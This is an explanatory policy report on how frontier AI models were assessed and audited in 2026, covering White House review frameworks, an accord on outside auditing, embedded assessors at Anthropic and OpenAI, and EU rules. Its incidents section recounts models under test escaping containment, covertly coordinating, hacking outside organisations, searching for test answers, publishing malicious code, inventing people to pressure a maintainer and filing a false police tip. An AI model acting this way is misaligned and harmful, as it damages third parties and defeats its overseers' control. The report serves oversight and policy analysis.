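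A company that refused a review could reasonably fear similar treatment. It might also lose government customers, particularly if the Pentagon began testing models for public bodies, as officials had discussed in May. Or it might miss the chance to supply hospitals and utilities under the order's security programme. Anthropic had further reason to worry because the Pentagon had already designated it a supply chain risk in a separate dispute.

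But none of these episodes shows the government punishing a refusal. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department when the department restricted its models, so cooperation had not protected it. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Thierer's: a leading American developer with a closed model would take a considerable risk by refusing. The framework looks voluntary for a developer of open models or a small company that never received an invitation, though they may be unable to join it.

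The public does not know whether any company has refused. In May, before the framework existed, people at top AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House's plans. Since August, a company could have declined a review, or offered the NSA two days instead of 30, without outsiders finding out.

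## The 2026 incidents in which models under test reached outside systems

Most of the arrangements described so far begin when a developer plans a release. In the summer and autumn of 2026, developers and testers disclosed cases in which models had done harm at other times, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. The models got into the computer systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The known damage was limited, but the cases are the best available evidence on when assessment should begin and how dangerous assessment itself can be.

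### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills. An internal research model never intended for release did most of the damage, and the released model GPT-5.6 Sol contributed less. Both ran with weakened safeguards in an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. They escaped through previously unknown flaws in the environment and searched Hugging Face for answers to the test.

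OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents (copies of a model that carry out computer tasks on their own) started leaving messages for one another during training in May and found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff saw no need to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared software store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, but the people handling the problem did not know that agents had been using the store to work together. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

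Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day, told Hugging Face, and disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face had already called in the FBI by the time the two companies spoke, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

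AISI had already evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI cited the results in its first disclosure. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions an outside assessment of the research model before the break-in. Because OpenAI had no plan to release that model, none of the voluntary arrangements clearly required an assessment.

Afterwards OpenAI invited in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety research organisation. They spent six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That period includes the break-in but not the sightings in May, the decision of 27 June, or the days after 13 July, when agents took control of part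 of OpenAI's own research network. The investigators were therefore much better placed to explain how the agents behaved than why nobody had stopped them.

### AISI's own incident

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI discovered that models in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

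AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, not assessing a model for release. The two models that misbehaved, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were already available to at least some customers, though not with the settings AISI used. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately given the agents internet access, which was its standard practice in such tests.

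The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to notify the users involved before publishing its account on 4 August.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are little evidence of how either model behaves in ordinary use. They are also unreliable as measurements because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, and the agent believed it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits.

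### The tests run by Irregular

The security company Irregular builds and runs hacking tests for several developers. In its tests of Anthropic's models, the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models broke into real systems that they at first took for part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that it had reached a real company.

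OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. By 24 July it had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. It notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July, though it had trouble reaching one of them, and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Spot checks would probably have missed them too, since a random sample of 300 records would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six runs.

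The search missed a batch of records. Anthropic (2026) explains that it relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic found the missing batch in August while preparing material for METR. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the batch contained a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information.

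This case is the most troubling for anyone who relies on assessment before release, though Anthropic considers it less worrying than the one with Mythos 5. Anthropic and an outside firm were testing an unfinished model, as they should, and it attacked a third party's system during the test. Nobody noticed for about seven months, by which time Anthropic had long since released the finished version.

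Meta disclosed a similar intrusion on 5 August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), the model was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July. It is unclear whether the test came before or after the release. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Irregular had alerted Meta and that Meta did not name the company affected. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular calls it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. In a letter two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned Meta's containment and how it decides to lower safeguards for a test.

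Google's Gemini had also entered three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular, and stopped each time after identifying the company as real. Willison (2026) noted Google's confirmation of this on 1 October. Developers have good reasons to hire a specialist tester, but when several hire the same one, a single mistake can affect them all.

### Why release is the wrong moment to start

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a model can cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The break-in at Hugging Face closely fits that argument. The 30-day government review in the June executive order applies only when a developer plans to release a model, and OpenAI did not plan to release the research model. Even an assessment before internal deployment might have come too late, because OpenAI's agents first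 reached the internet during training.

Testing the research model's abilities sooner would not obviously have prevented the break-in either. OpenAI was already testing them, and the agents attacked Hugging Face to do well in the test. The company lacked close monitoring of its evaluations and clear rules about who could stop one. It had a system that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, since the company had improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident. Still, an outside assessor could have discovered the gap in May by asking which tests the system covered. Such a check concerns the company's practices, so it does not require a release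 date or access to the model.

Assessment at release is still useful. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. A model may therefore be fairly safe as a product even if it is dangerous in its developer's laboratory. Testers can check the product only when it is nearly finished, because developers keep changing the safeguards until then.

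The incidents are therefore a reason for additional assessment during training and internal use, though this would take considerable effort. OpenAI says its new precautions took substantial engineering work and delayed its research. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI set this rule itself and could relax it.

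### The danger in lowering safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all lowered safeguards for the tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses that this was intentional in its own cases and in AISI's. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found, but leaving them on would have defeated the purpose of the tests. Testers therefore have to rely on containment. OpenAI's models broke through their containment, Irregular's containment had a gap nobody knew about, and AISI had chosen to allow internet access.

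Impossible tasks seem to have made the incidents worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. In Anthropic's January case, the model repeatedly tried to abandon a task that had become impossible, but a flaw in the setup prevented it from stopping. AISI also suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some of its agents broke rules even when they had everything they needed to succeed. Giving a model a way to stop is an easy precaution, but it will not be enough by itself.

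AISI answers the charge that testing is dangerous by saying that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", so that developers can deal with it before more capable models spread. This argument has considerable merit. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way, and nobody had instructed the model to deceive. A test with the filters on might not have revealed the behaviour. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to look for similar cases, which probably helped reveal the Meta case.

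AISI's description of the test as a "controlled evaluation" is too generous, because the person who stopped the malicious code was a software maintainer who had never agreed to take part. A test also exposes bad behaviour only if somebody looks at the results, and in Anthropic's January case nobody did until August. It is uncertain whether the public would otherwise have encountered the same behaviour later in products that keep their safeguards. This is more likely with open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, and OpenAI expects such models to reach comparable abilities soon.

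AISI has promised to limit internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. These measures are better than giving up such tests, because outsiders learn less about what the next model can do while testing is paused. Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its pre-release models after the three incidents it disclosed in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

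### The warnings inside OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the break-in, according to a New York Times story reprinted by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). In emails the newspaper saw, they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

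OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns, and acted promptly on flaws that outside researchers reported. He also acknowledged a need to improve faster and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development, according to a Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). The company had also announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (凤凰网, 2026).

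The employees are anonymous, and it is unclear which models they meant. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led the attack, so a launch date is unlikely to have rushed that model's tests. But the employees' complaint about monitoring matches what OpenAI later found. If the newspaper's account is right, staff had identified the weakness in time, and executives gave more weight to the release schedule. An outside assessor with no product to launch would have had less reason to put the schedule first, though it would also have needed some way to make OpenAI act on its warnings.

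### Whether companies must tell governments

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An assessment before release would not have shortened the delay before the government found out, whatever stage the model had reached.

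On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, some involving US government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes them as much less severe than the earlier intrusions. One of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. During an automated test, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade several kinds of action but not submitting forms. The police system had marked the tip as spam, but the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring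 worked.

| Incident | When it happened | When those affected learned whose model was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | By 4 August, in GitHub's case |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 27 July, for the two organisations it reached |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | By 9 September |
| Medicare portal | June | September |
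| Visa applications | May and August | 8 October |

The White House responded to Anthropic's October disclosure within hours. The leaders of the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said in a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

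Despite the headline, the statement is not a binding rule. It cites no law or regulation and does not define an incident. It warns that the government will not tolerate late reports but names no penalty, and Curi and colleagues note that it left enforcement unclear. It mentions a memorandum of understanding that the administration had recently reached with the leading developers. A company would still be unwise to ignore the demand, since the administration had restricted Anthropic's models in June by other means. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force later urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report serious incidents. If so, officials were still relying largely on companies to come forward.

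The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July, would not have closed the gap either. It would require large developers to report certain serious events, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the duty would apply only outside red-teaming "or other structured testing". The duty would apparently not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, even though the bill's sponsors named it as an example of the danger.

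METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR's investigation at Anthropic, initially eight weeks with wide access to staff and test records, comes closer to this than the six-day one at OpenAI. Both companies had to agree to the terms of the investigations.

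## The September 2026 White House accord and the assessors placed inside companies

The incidents of summer 2026 pressured developers to accept closer scrutiny. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent checks on how companies control their frontier models. Trump posted the text, one page plus a page of signatures, on Truth Social. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the US testing centre examine its models, did not sign.

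### Four layers of control

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
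2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside auditing firm and an audit committee of the board. The accord goes further than the pledges of 2023 and 2024, which mostly concerned tests of the model. It covers training, which is when OpenAI's agents first found a way onto the internet, and it asks outsiders to examine the company's controls. Such an examination might have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the break-in at Hugging Face.

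The published accounts of the accord mention no deadline for companies to put the four layers in place, and no qualifications or minimum access for the outside auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the developers under audit will help decide what a good audit is. The auditor reports to the board committee, and nobody appears to have a duty to tell the public anything. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

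Suppose an auditor finds that the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, has left one of its products without filters. The auditor tells the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes the problem. The company could still release Heron in the meantime, and customers might never hear of the finding.

### Reactions to the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In defending the accord, Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex, even though the accord asks every signatory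 to bring in an outside auditor.

Two signatories, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, were more cautious and described the accord as a start. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, though the companies committed to them regardless. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

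Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. Pascal told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but, as Duball points out, left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it is perhaps the agency best placed to pursue a company that signed the accord and then ignored it.

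The accord might have helped the OpenAI employees whose security warnings executives had ignored, because they could have taken their concerns to an outside auditor or a board committee. But if the committee had agreed with the executives, the accord would not have brought the dispute to anyone else's attention.

### What an audit could involve

Researchers had already proposed much more detailed versions of the accord's outside audit. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues set out a plan for "frontier AI auditing", in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover risks from deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions.

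The plan includes four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 reflects the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines its risks more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

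The scale would help readers judge how thorough an audit under the accord had been. Without it, "an independent auditor found the controls to be working" could mean that the auditor had read the company's own summary or had spent months trying to defeat the controls. Under the plan, a finding would also lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model.

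Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that supervises the firms auditing American companies' accounts. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final approval from the government. Without such a body, a developer can choose the most lenient auditor available. The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would probably get more work if developers adopted the plan, but they would also be supervised more strictly than they are now.

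### Why assessors want to be inside

Embedded assessment is one way to give auditors the access they need. Under the proposal GovAI published in September, assessors would normally work in the developer's offices, with the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. They could examine live systems that a company can't safely copy and send out, and ask the people who built a system about surprising results.

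GovAI recommends that assessors cover at least three subjects: how the company monitors its agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development. The assessment would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company would have to give a reason for refusing a request for information. It could remove sensitive material from a report, but not a finding just because it disliked it. Serious disagreements would go to the board and, if they remained unresolved, eventually to a government body.

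Placing assessors inside companies also has drawbacks. Assessors working in a company's office see secrets unrelated to their assignment, and its engineers have to spend time answering questions. Developers may also worry that assessors will uncover something that exposes the company to a lawsuit. GovAI suggests supervising assessors, limiting what they can take away, and temporarily barring them from joining a competitor.

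Ajeya Cotra, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, raises a more basic doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standard safety claims that outsiders could check, and researchers have not settled on a way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can ask a bank how much money is in an account, but no comparable check exists for whether Heron would sabotage its developer, so the public would have to rely on the auditor's judgement. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be open, because researchers need to inspect it to develop safety standards.

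The objection is strong for questions about a model's intentions, but weaker for simpler ones that an auditor can answer today, such as whether a monitoring system covers every agent in the company.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised embedded assessors before the accord. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to them in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. The accord is weaker than either promise because it calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator.

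*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The six team members can use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that they have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information from their reports. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. It is in early talks with several other organisations, including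 Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. Each of the four assessors has a particular task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and the two sides have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.
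- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire doesn't fit well in this group, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

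| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Fixed pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Material that OpenAI agrees each task needs |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None for Transluce, though OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for confidential material to come out |
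| Delay | None announced | OpenAI can request one |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce may not report on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI's terms are the narrower of the two. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable to" employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise.

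Conversations with staff are especially restricted. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring had gone to Apollo Research instead, its team could have looked for supporting records. Without them, it would have needed OpenAI's confirmation to make the complaint public. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo Research could disclose the refusal.

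The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter even more, because the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one of them. If Transluce saw signs of similar behaviour in another such model, it could not tell the public. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its complete findings and is much better placed than Transluce to delay a release.

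In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the list. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the access covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A narrow task also has an advantage, because a small team with six weeks is more likely to finish it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

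Payment is a problem at both companies. METR and Transluce refuse money from the developers they assess, but both rely on those developers for computing power or models. Accenture does accept payment, which gives it an obvious reason to keep a client as large as Anthropic happy. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

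### What the assessors have found

In METR's first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, according to GovAI. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI and also found weaknesses, according to a summary of related reports in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

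METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, with access to some confidential material. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence, including its own tests, had since appeared.

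The most substantial result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It examines how much AI was speeding up AI development, which matters because safeguards and oversight may fail to keep pace. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, so most of the assessment took place before Anthropic announced its new arrangement. Their work was equivalent to two and a half people working full time, or nearly 140 working days in total, compared with about 18 working days for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

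The assessors interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

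METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's own account. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this was news because Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that the figure was 1.97.

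The public report would therefore have left readers more certain than Anthropic was. No test of a finished model could have revealed this difference, and Anthropic had little incentive to point it out. The finding is the best evidence so far that assessors inside a company can tell the public something useful.

The same assessment shows how much the company still controls. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, since the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress. But the redactions leave the public in the situation Cotra warned about, having to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

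Anthropic also withdrew part of the work midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR disclosed the change, so readers know that the question is open, but an answer would have helped them judge how seriously Anthropic takes its own warnings.

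This work probably exceeds level 1 of the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed in its depth of access, but it covers too few of Anthropic's risks to meet level 2, which requires a broad assessment. OpenAI's new pilots are harder to place because they have barely begun. Transluce cannot finish its six weeks before mid-January 2027.

### How far the assessors resemble bank examiners

Amodei's September essay compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Both work on the premises, read internal records, talk to staff and can notice problems as they develop. GovAI points to similar on-site inspections in nuclear power and meat production.

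Bank examiners, however, have legal authority. Under the American statute that GovAI cites, federal examiners can examine all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Their agency can fine the bank or order it to stop a dangerous practice. The bank cannot end a line of inquiry partway through, as Anthropic did with METR's check on computing power. National banks also pay for their supervision, but the fees are compulsory, so they can't save money by dismissing an inconvenient examiner.

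METR publishes its conclusions, which makes it more useful to the public in one respect than a bank examiner, whose reports are normally confidential. But an examiner can get a bank to change without telling anyone else, while METR depends on publicity to put pressure on a company, so redactions weaken METR much more than secrecy weakens an examiner.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers the comparison with banking so misleading that it could undermine real regulation. Gyges criticises METR's lack of both legal authority and independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff, and that free use of AI models is worth money even if METR takes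 no cash.

METR's disclosures partly address this concern. During the November assessment, a member of its team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR reported this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Its published findings have also been critical enough that favouritism is unlikely to explain them. But readers learn from disclosure only that a conflict exists. Brundage and colleagues recommend a rule against staff moving directly between assessor and developer, which would remove some of the temptation.

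Gyges also points out that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. This is a good reason not to expect METR to watch the whole company, but a weaker objection to a limited investigation, since the equivalent of two and a half people produced the November findings.

### Whether a company can shut an assessor out

A developer that invites an assessor in can withdraw the invitation. Gyges writes that METR's staff must know Anthropic can remove them if they do not "play nice". METR also noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An assessor in this position may soften a finding without being asked.

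The usual reply is that throwing out a well-known assessor would look terrible, especially for a company that had just promised to admit one. Anthropic's record gives this some support. METR criticised the company's evidence in May, and Anthropic gave METR much more access in August and October. But public interest in AI safety was intense at the time, and Anthropic might behave differently if a finding threatened an important release.

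A company can also limit an assessor without expelling it, by declining an interview, dropping a question or letting a pilot end. This is easier for OpenAI, which could let the fixed terms of Transluce or Apollo Research expire. Anthropic would have to end an ongoing arrangement, which outsiders would be more likely to notice.

The assessors' main protection is their right to describe the conditions they worked under. METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to similar disclosures an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. These reports should show fairly soon whether OpenAI is widening access as it has said it will. They would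 not oblige OpenAI to widen it, whereas some bills before Congress would place government evaluators inside companies by law.

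## Binding rules: what the law already requires and what has been proposed

An embedded assessor can criticise a company but cannot make it change anything. The European Union, California and China already have laws that impose some duties on developers before release, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws leave the first assessment to the developer, and they differ mainly in who sees the results and what a government can do about them. Britain is still debating whether to legislate.

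### What the EU requires before release

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, requires the developer to evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

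Article 55 requires only the developer to test the model. The expectation of outside testing comes from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Meta is the most prominent developer that has not. A company that does not sign must prove its compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

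The code's safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require a full risk assessment before a model goes on the EU market. The company then gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable. It must also include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can check the company's interpretation. The company may redact only what national security law requires, but it does not have to publish the full report.

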